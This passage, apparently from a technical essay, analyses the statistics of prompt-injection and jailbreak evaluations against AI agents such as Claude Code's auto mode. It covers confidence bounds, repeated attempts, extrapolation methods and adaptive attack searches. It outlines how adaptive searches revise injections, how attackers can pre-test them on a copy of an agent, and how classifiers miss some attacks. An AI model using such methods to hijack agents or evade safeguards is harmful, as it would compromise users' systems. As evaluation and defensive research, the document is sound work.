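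The three Claude models were all tested on the same 72 scenarios, so if those scenarios left out a kind of attack that works, it was missing from all three tests. Pooling the models' 2,160 failed attempts therefore doesn't justify lowering the bound to 0.14%.

### Repeated attempts in one scenario

The same problem affects the ten attempts in each scenario. Suppose 5% of possible scenarios always end in a hijacking and the rest never do. The average rate is 5%, but the nine attempts after the first in each scenario add no information. If every scenario instead has the same 5% chance of a hijacking on each attempt, another attempt in the same scenario is as informative as an attempt in a new one.

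The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures where a test lies between these extremes. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. In the first example ρ is 1, and in the second it is 0. With m attempts per scenario, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

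*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real evaluations of language models. One benchmark contained many variants of each school math question, and ρ between variants was 0.74. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 question templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, ρ was about 0.04. The formula somewhat underestimated the effect in the math benchmark, but its predictions became accurate once Qiu accounted for the limited number of templates.

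The table applies different values of ρ to the auto mode evaluation. The first and last rows are exact if the scenarios are independent, and the middle rows are approximations.

| Intraclass correlation, ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every attempt is new information) | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.04 (as for Qiu's repositories) | 1.36 | 529 | 0.56% |
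| 0.74 (as for Qiu's math templates) | 7.66 | 94 | 3.1% |
| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

The 4.1% bound doesn't depend on ρ, because it needs only the first attempt in each of the 72 scenarios, and repetition can't have affected those attempts. Since the other 648 attempts, nine per scenario, also failed, 4.1% is also an upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once.

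A tester can't estimate ρ when every attack fails, because the results don't vary. The usual corrections for clustering fail for the same reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warned against treating several answers to one question as independent, and recommended clustered standard errors for related questions. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But Miller's formula adds up products of deviations from the average score, and with no successes every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too. NIST proposes mixed models, which separately estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when an AI model answers the same question again. Its analysis used results from 22 AI models. A single AI model with no hijackings would not provide enough data to fit a mixed model,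 so information about ρ has to come from other tests or other AI models.

The evidence on ρ is mixed. In the replayed AgentDojo runs described earlier, repeated runs from one starting point usually agreed, which suggests a high ρ for that small model. The coding test in the system card suggests a lower ρ for Opus 5, because ρ can't exceed the highest success rate in any scenario, and none there was above 16.5%. If the auto mode scenarios behaved similarly, the design effect would be at most about 2.5 and the bound would be about 1%. That is a reasonable guess, but the attacks and safeguards differed, so only the 4.1% bound holds without taking a value of ρ from another test.

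### Four premises behind the bound

Both bounds depend on four premises that the 720 failures can't confirm.

**The upper bound assumes that the scenarios are independent draws.** Tests often contain families of scenarios that share an environment, an attacker goal or a way of phrasing the injection. If, for illustration, the 72 scenarios were 12 families of 6, and scenarios in a family were as closely related as Qiu's math variants, the effective sample size would be about 15 and the upper bound about 18%. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how the scenarios relate to one another. To check the assumption, a reader needs to know how many distinct environments, goals and types of attack they cover.

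**The bound assumes that the success check is accurate.** If the check detects only half of all hijackings, the true rate could be as high as 0.83%, twice the bound of 0.42%. Injections that never reach the agent also look like failed attacks. If they were as common here as in the benchmark that Shaw audited (39 of 43), only about 67 attempts would have reached the agent, and the bound would be 4.4% even if the attempts were independent.

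The comparison runs make such a large error unlikely. The attacks hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol many times, so the injections could work and the check could detect a hijacking. The check also recorded at least one success in Claude Code, since the average for unprotected Claude models was 0.09% rather than zero. It could still have missed an occasional hijacking. Testers can look for these by reading a random sample of the runs marked as failed attacks.

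An upper bound on how often one version of an agent is hijacked doesn't automatically apply to later versions. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code version 2.1.205, the latest on July 17, 2026. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists changes that Anthropic made in early September, including a rule that stopped auto mode from approving three categories of risky action unless the user's settings mark them as expected. Later versions can also have Anthropic's servers review actions, in place of separate requests to the classifier. These changes may have made hijackings rarer, but tests of version 2.1.205 can't show whether they did. When a tester finds a successful attack and the developer fixes it, the count of attempts also starts again at zero for the fixed version, and the scenario that led to the fix is no longer a fair test.

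The tested setup also differed from what many customers use. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools so that both companies' agents would have the same ones. The test therefore left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic advises reading the results as measuring the underlying model rather than every safeguard in a particular deployment.

The least realistic premise is that future attacks come from the tested distribution. The injections were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, and then transferred to the tested models. Anthropic notes that every tested model therefore faced attacks it had not seen before. This helps make the comparison between models fair, but injections tuned on Opus 5 itself might work better.

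The 3/n rule became popular in medicine, where its premise is easier to defend because the next hundred patients will probably resemble the last hundred. Attackers, however, choose their injections and can stop using the ones that fail, so future attacks may differ from those already seen.

Another test in Anthropic's announcement shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to test the auto mode classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of these attacks. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find cases the classifier would miss. The figure also measures the classifier alone, whereas in the Trajectory Labs test an attack had to get past both the model and the classifier. Still, a system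 can record no successful attacks in one test even if its classifier misses 7% of the attacks in another.

### An attack outside the test

On August 8, Willison (2026) wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation of the result (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post). Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack built for Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three of five runs in two configurations and in four of five in another.

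Five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. These are the exact two-sided 95% intervals, assuming independent runs.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7% to 94.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28.4% to 99.5% |

The lowest limit in the table, 14.7%, is still about 35 times the 0.42% bound and more than three times the 4.1% bound. The results could overstate the success rate if Rehberger chose these configurations because they did well in the same runs. But showing that an attack can work takes only one success, and he had ten in fifteen runs. Rehberger calls his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive" in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

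Both findings can be correct because they are estimates of different quantities. Trajectory Labs estimated A(D), the average success rate over its set of injections and scenarios. Rehberger estimated p(a, s), the success rate of one attack in one setting, after designing the attack to work there. Crosley points out that this attack was not in the 72 scenarios.

The two results would be compatible even if the attack belonged to the tested population. Suppose it accounts for 1 in 200 attacks in that population and works 60% of the time, while all the others fail. The average success rate is then 0.3%, below the 0.42% bound, and a random sample of 72 scenarios would have about a 70% chance of not including the attack.

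In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agrees with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker. On that view, it is a different kind of attack from those Trajectory Labs tested, and even a much larger set of ordinary injections might not have included anything like it. The distinction matters less to users, whose computers would be compromised either way.

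Anthropic had not promised that auto mode would stop every attack. In its August announcement, it said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers, and recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic also warns on the *permission modes* page of its product documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". By Rehberger's account, when he reported the attack, the company replied that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real protection came from isolating the agent within the operating system and restricting its network access.

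## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

C(k), the chance that at least one of k attempts in a scenario succeeds, has a simple formula when every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and no outcome affects the next:

C(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

While k × p is small, C(k) is close to k × p, and doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. The curve then flattens as it approaches 100%. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99.99% in 1,000.

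### The results for Claude Opus 4.5

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 at three limits on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran the test with attacks from a public competition it had held that spring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the organizers selected 4,700 attacks as a benchmark. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks that had worked on several models, so even the single-attempt figure reflects strong attacks. The benchmark also contains direct attacks, in which the user types the adversarial text, so the results may not measure injected instructions alone.

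*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the values from Anthropic's chart. The last two columns show the result of applying the formula to each model's success rate on one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula, 10 attempts | Formula, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
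| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53.1% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74.0% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 73.7% | over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula overestimates the chance of at least one success in ten attempts by less than five percentage points. For a hundred attempts, it predicts that fewer than 1% of scenarios would have no successful attempt, but in the test 37% had none.

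### Why differences between scenarios matter

The formula fails here because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average rate is 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives a 65% chance of success in ten attempts and nearly 100% in a hundred. The correct averages are 45% and 50%, because attempts in the second scenario never succeed, however many are made.

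The same error occurs whenever rates differ. For any k above 1, the chance of surviving, (1 − p)^k, bends upward when plotted against p, so its average over several different values of p is greater than its value at their average (Jensen's inequality). Averaging the rates first therefore understates how many scenarios survive and overstates C(k).

Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Of the scenarios in which Opus 4.5 resisted the first ten attempts, about 44% had a successful attack in the next ninety. A constant success rate of 0.65% per attempt would produce that result, well below the 4.7% measured on a single attempt.

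*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) provides more direct evidence, with separate results for 21 scenarios, 11 of them indirect injections. In each scenario, an automated attacker made 50 attempts against an agent built on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and below 20% in nine. Three of those nine had no successes, although 50 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence.

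Because the error always goes in the same direction, the simple formula is still useful as a ceiling. It can also be applied to blocks of attempts. On another Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reports, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A budget of 150 attempts is ten blocks of 15, so the corresponding rate for Opus 5 is at most

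1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 = 18.3%.

The chance of success with more attempts is also at least 2.0%, because extra attempts can't reduce it. The auto mode evaluation, in which all 720 attempts failed, gave an upper bound of 4.1% for an attacker with ten attempts per scenario. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 34% for an attacker with a hundred attempts per scenario. These upper bounds hold only if attempts within a scenario are independent and the attacker does not improve.

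### Estimating C(k) from recorded attempts

If a tester has made n attempts in a scenario and c of them succeeded, there is a better way to estimate C(k) than putting c/n into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to measure how often at least one of k computer programs written by a model would pass its tests. Imagine choosing k of the n recorded attempts at random. The chance that the selection contains no success is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The estimate is therefore

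1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

The tester calculates this for each scenario and averages the results. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true C(k).

The toy table near the beginning had five scenarios with ten attempts each and 0, 1, 0, 4 and 0 hijackings. For k = 5, the estimate is 50% for the scenario with one hijacking and 97.6% for the one with four. The average over all five scenarios is 29.5%. Reading the table from left to right gave only 20% because the second scenario's one hijacking came on the tenth attempt, whereas the estimator accounts for every possible order of the attempts.

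Two common shortcuts give different answers for the same data.

| Method | Estimate of C(5) |
|---|---|
| Pool all attempts (5 of 50), then apply the formula | 41.0% |
| Apply the formula to each scenario's observed rate, then average | 26.6% |
| Unbiased estimator for each scenario, then average | 29.5% |

Pooling overstates the risk for the reason given above. The other shortcut tends to understate it because the observed rate in each scenario is uncertain. An observed rate that is too high raises the estimate less than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it, so chance errors don't cancel out.

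The estimator cannot be used when k is larger than n, because it is impossible to choose 20 attempts from a record of ten. No other formula gives an unbiased estimate in that case either. For a fixed scenario, C(k) is a polynomial in p of degree k, while the average value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial of degree at most n, so the two cannot be equal for every p when k is larger than n. Estimating the risk at 1,000 attempts from a record of 100 therefore requires an assumption about the scenarios.

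### Extrapolating with a beta distribution

The usual assumption is that the scenarios' success rates follow a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more scenarios close to zero. The share of scenarios that survive k attempts is then a product of k fractions:

S(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

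Each fraction is the share of the remaining scenarios that survive one more attempt. The fractions get closer to 1 as the easy scenarios drop out, and for large k the product is approximately a constant times k^(−α). This power law falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^k. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share in half. If every scenario had the same rate, ten times as many attempts would reduce a surviving share of 50% to 0.1%.

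Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in data on repeated attempts at 128 math problems and repeated *jailbreaks*, attacks meant to make a chat model answer a request it should refuse, on 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially, as the simple formula implies. Averaged over all of them, the gap usually shrank as a power law. They proved that a power law appears only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates has a particular shape near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception. Attackers broke it on every request within the number of attempts they were allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve, and the attackers' average success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

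We can test this on Opus 4.5 by fitting α and β to the results at one and ten attempts, then comparing the forecast for a hundred attempts with the measurement. The fit gives α ≈ 1.15 and β ≈ 23.4, and a forecast of 85%. That is closer than the simple formula's 99%, but still 22 points above the measured 63%. For the other four models, the same procedure also gives forecasts that are too high, by 3 to 12 points.

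Fitting all three points by least squares gives α ≈ 0.31 and β ≈ 4.2. The resulting curve passes near the results for ten and a hundred attempts but not the result for a single attempt. A cruder model fits better, in which no attack ever works in 37% of scenarios and each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | Beta, fitted to 1 and 10 attempts | Beta, fitted to all three points | 63% of scenarios breakable, 37% not |
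|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 85% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | Not measured | 99% | 82% | 63.0% |

The crude model is probably not exactly right. When fitted in the same way to the other four AI models, it overestimates the success rate at ten attempts by 4 to 11 points. But for Opus 4.5, the last two columns are both close to the measured result at a hundred attempts, and they differ by 19 points at a thousand. To tell which is right, a tester needs more than three averages: the counts for each scenario and, ideally, results for larger numbers of attempts.

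### Forecasts from counts for each scenario

An older forecasting method calculates the success rate at each k up to the number of recorded attempts, plots it on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain that this works badly because all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and because the power law may not yet apply at small k. Some of the forecasts were above 100%. They instead fit the beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each problem. They also make more attempts on the problems with the fewest successes, because the difference between a 0.01% and a 1% success rate matters a great deal over 1,000 attempts, while the difference between 25% and 75% hardly matters.

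Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a similar method, which they call SABER. ("Best-of-N" means that the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one success.) They tested it on jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges, or twelve combinations in all. For each combination, they recorded 100 attempts per request and forecast the success rate at 1,000 in three steps:

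1. Count the successes for each request.
2. Find the α and β under which those counts are most likely.
3. Start from the share of requests that survived 100 attempts, and multiply it by (100/1,000)^α to forecast the share that will survive 1,000.

SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The comparison method, which put each request's observed rate into the simple formula, was off by 12.04 points. In SABER's worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

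The experiment also showed that a test with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order for a persistent attacker. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often than adding a specially generated ending when the attacker had one attempt, but more often when the attacker had 15.

These small errors could be larger for a hijacking rate near zero. The true success rates at 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, so most requests had already produced plenty of successes to fit. Nine of the twelve forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety estimate. SABER can give a confidence interval for its forecast, but the interval reflects only the uncertainty in α, not the possibility that the rates don't follow a beta distribution.

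### Forecasts from the strongest attacks

SABER's forecasts depend on the hardest cases, those where many attempts fail. For an agent that resists almost every attack, it is more urgent to know how strong the best attack will be when attackers try far more attacks than the testers did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each attack's probability of success, even for attacks that would usually fail.

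Their method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line when the logarithm of the share of attacks that exceed a high score is plotted against that score. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test. To forecast the strongest of 100,000 attacks, they extend the line to the score that only 1 attack in 100,000 should exceed and convert that score back into a probability.

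The tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four Claude models from 2024. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 requests. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these to estimate the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

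They also forecast C(k), the chance that at least one request succeeds, for an attacker who tries many different requests once each. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments used a shortcut that is hard to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent can carry out an attacker's goal through many different sequences of actions, and its next input depends on what its tools return, so a tester would usually have to run each attack many times. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities from repeated replies, at least 100 for each request. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly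 predicted whether it would exceed 50% three times out of four. They suggest that importance sampling, which makes rare outcomes more common and then corrects for the change, could reduce the number of runs needed.

### What breaks the extrapolation

Some scenarios can't be broken by any number of attempts. For example, an attacker can't make an agent send money if it has no payment tool. A beta distribution gives no scenario a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extended model in which a fraction π of scenarios have a rate of zero and the rest follow a beta distribution. The overall success rate then levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate, because a scenario that never breaks looks the same in the data as one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts. Even Kazdan and colleagues, who had 10,000 recorded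 attempts per problem, could not measure rates below about 1 in 10,000. A tester can set π above zero with more confidence if there is a reason outside the data, such as a missing tool or a permission rule that always applies.

The methods also need some successes. When every attempt fails, the best-fitting beta distribution has a mean of zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. The auto mode evaluation therefore supports the upper bound of 34% at a hundred attempts, but no forecast below it.

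A test with too few scenarios can miss the kinds in which an agent is most vulnerable, however many attempts it makes in each. Anthropic used an automated attacker to test Opus 4.5 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The published success rates at 200 attempts (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests about 14 scenarios. So are the figures that VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If 5% of possible scenarios are of an especially vulnerable kind, a random selection of 14 has a 49% chance of containing none of them. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points, but their success rates were so high that missing one rare kind of request made little difference. Jones and colleagues face a similar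 problem with attacks, because their line depends on only the ten highest scores, and a different sample could have a different top ten.

**Attackers who improve.** All of these methods assume that the hundredth attempt in a scenario has the same chance of success as the first. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adjust their prompts in response to failures, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. If an attacker improves, even the ceiling can be too low. For example, a hypothetical attacker might start with a 0.1% chance of success and multiply it by 1.05 after each failure. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would then be 93%, compared with 9.5% at a constant 0.1%.

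Even with an adaptive attacker, the measured success rate can rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and in 10.0% of scenarios with 200 attempts, for which the formula gives about 45%. In that test, differences between scenarios evidently slowed the rise more than the attacker's learning sped it up. A better attacker could change that balance, and Anthropic warns in the same system card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably succeed more often.

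### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Outside a test, the number of attempts an attacker gets depends on where they can plant text. An attacker who emails a support inbox may get hundreds of attempts if no person reads the messages, while one who must edit a shared document that colleagues read every day may get only one or two.

A simple model shows how much detection can help. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure someone notices and blocks the attacker with probability d. An attacker who continues until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

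p / (p + d − p × d).

If p is 0.1% and nobody ever notices the failed attempts, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If defenders notice 1% of failures, the chance of eventual success falls to 9.1%, and if they notice 10%, it falls to 1.0%. Even an unreliable alarm is therefore valuable against an attacker who needs hundreds of tries. It helps much less when p is 50%, because noticing 10% of failures then reduces the chance only to 91%.

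Safeguards that scan incoming content could raise such an alarm, but it helps only if someone acts on it. A filter that silently removes each injection leaves the attacker free to send another. Blocking must also apply to the attacker, not just to one email address or account, because an attacker who can open a new account gets a new set of attempts.

Some attempts never reach the victim's defenses. Anyone can subscribe to a widely sold agent, test injections on a copy of the expected scenario, and send the victim only the one that worked best. The victim sees a single attempt, and only the agent's provider could notice the earlier failures.

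## What changes when the attacker learns from failures

The forecasts in the previous section assume that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to decide what to try next, so the chance of success can rise during the test. If a test with such an attacker records no hijackings, that result is harder to interpret than the same result from a static test, because past failures don't limit how likely an attempt that uses a new idea is to succeed.

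### How an adaptive search works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker proposes an injection, runs the agent on it, scores the result, and uses the scores to choose what to revise. A person, a language model or an optimization program can propose the injections. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

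The score largely determines how fast the search improves. If it records only success or failure, a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt, and the search is little better than guessing until something works. Most searches therefore give credit for partial progress. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++*, checks which parts of the attacker's goal the agent completed. One language model then reviews the failed run, and another revises the injection. The software also keeps a record of different approaches so it doesn't use the whole budget on variations of one idea.

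### What automated searches have found

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, filters and models trained to resist attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. For one defense, a model trained to resist injections, an automated search raised the success rate to 96%, from a reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

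Their results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show that a static test may reveal little even when every attack fails. AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate against the model, both without added defenses and with each of seven. If the attack ran once on each of the 80 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3.7%, but that bound applies only to the standard attack. The automated search, which could use other attacks and make up to 800 queries per case, hijacked the unprotected model in 75% of cases and the protected versions in 47% to 81%.

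BrowseSafe-Adapt ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. It tried the original injection first, then up to 63 revisions, and stopped at the first success. Part of the increase it found must come from repetition, which can greatly raise the success rate even without revision. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gave a small chat model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no attack added. In an earlier study, the model had complied with 31% of them on one attempt. With 50 attempts per request and a setting that makes replies more random, it complied at least once with 83%. The best of 17 specialized jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different automated judge.

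The simple formula from the previous section gives an upper bound on what repetition alone could have achieved in BrowseSafe-Adapt. The third column shows this bound for each agent, calculated from its success rate with the original injections.

| Agent's model | Original injection, 1 attempt | Ceiling for 64 repeats | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
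| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted rate is more than twice the ceiling, so revision must have helped. The ceilings are uncertain because the original injections succeeded only five or six times against each of these models, but even using the 95% upper bounds on those success rates raises the ceilings only to about 50%. For Sonnet 5, the adapted rate is below the ceiling, so revision's contribution can't be determined from these figures alone.

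The attacker's success rate also depended heavily on the goal. Some goals required only a false or altered answer, while others required a change in an application, such as a sent message. The search achieved 40.57% of the answer goals against Sonnet 5 but only 7.90% of the goals that required a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The combined rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of unauthorized payments.

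The same tasks tended to be vulnerable across models, although the software searched for attacks on each model separately. It found a successful attack against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of these it also found one against each of the other six agents.

### What people found in the Arena competition

Human attackers also learn from failures. In Dziemian and colleagues' Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

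The organizers later reran a selection of the successful attacks. Many failed the second time, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The average attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, while the 44 selected attacks that had already succeeded against it had a chance of roughly 50% or more, so the average greatly understates the risk to a user whose agent reads one of those 44.

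The organizers call their results an upper bound because participants knew more than real attackers usually do. That is a good reason to expect ordinary real-world attempts to succeed less often than those in the competition. But 0.5% is not an upper bound on the success rate of the best attack, which was far higher in the competition.

### Why a successful search gives a lower bound

Let M be the success rate of the best injection that any attacker could use in a scenario. A successful search gives a lower bound on M in three steps:

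1. The tester chooses one injection that the search found and runs it again several times. These runs are independent and have the same chance of success, p.
2. The exact binomial method gives a lower bound on p. Five successes in five new runs, for example, show with 95% confidence that p is at least 55%.
3. The chosen injection is one of those an attacker could use, so M is at least as large as p.

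The argument requires that the attacker could plant the same text in the same place and that the success check is accurate. It doesn't depend on how the search worked, how many other candidates failed, or whether the discovery was lucky.

A failed search doesn't support a similar argument. Suppose 10,000 adaptive attempts all fail. To conclude that M is small, the tester also needs reason to believe that the search would probably have found a strong injection if one existed. The failures alone don't provide that reason, because a poor search fails whether or not a strong injection exists. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

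Let p₁ be the chance that the attacker's first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given what happened in the first, and so on. If these chances add up to more than 3, the probability that every attempt fails is below 5%. After n failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attempts made so far had an average chance of success of at most 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 failures, even though the attacker was adapting. But attempt 10,001 may use an idea that none of the others tried, and its chance of success could be anything up to 100%.

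A failed search could give an upper bound on M if we assume that attackers can use only a limited class of attacks, that the search is efficient, or that future attackers will resemble the tested ones.

### Limiting the class of attacks

If the attacker has only a short list of possible injections, a tester can try them all. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) used such a list against Jev, a model that chooses from a list of permitted actions instead of writing text. In each of 510 cases, the search tried the starting version and 24 others from 72 possible ways of presenting the attacker's request. Testing all 72 repeatedly would have given an upper bound on the success rate of the best one. But a tester would learn little from that bound about actual attackers, who can write whatever they like.

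An upper bound on how often an agent follows injected instructions is more convincing if the system's design enforces it. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not change the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. With these defenses, searching for attacks is useful mainly for finding mistakes in the implementation. But many tasks don't allow such a plan. An agent that must do whatever a colleague's email requests can't choose its actions before reading the email.

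Restricting the agent to approved actions is a weaker limit. Jev could select only actions on its list, but in Wu and Lim's test the list included the action the attacker wanted. This would often be the case in practice, since an email agent, for example, needs permission to send email.

### Knowing how good the search is

A tester who knows how often a search finds attacks that exist can calculate what its failure is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this by comparing two probabilities: the search's chance of success against an unsafe system, q₁, and against an acceptably safe one, q₀. A failed search multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

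(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one failed search divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that a static test would need about 4,400 prompts without a success to provide equally strong evidence that a system's rate of harmful outputs is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the search succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system, a failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. A high attack success rate on weak systems therefore doesn't show that a search is useful for certifying strong ones.

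The experiments by Nasr and colleagues allow a rough estimate of q₁. They ran both the automated search and a competition with human attackers on 29 scenarios. The humans together broke all 29, so a working attack existed in every one. The search, with 800 queries per scenario, broke 20 (69%) and missed the other nine (31%).

Suppose a tester believes beforehand that a new scenario has a 50% chance of being breakable, and that the search would miss 31% of breakable scenarios. After a failed search, the chance that the scenario is breakable is

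(0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5) = 24%.

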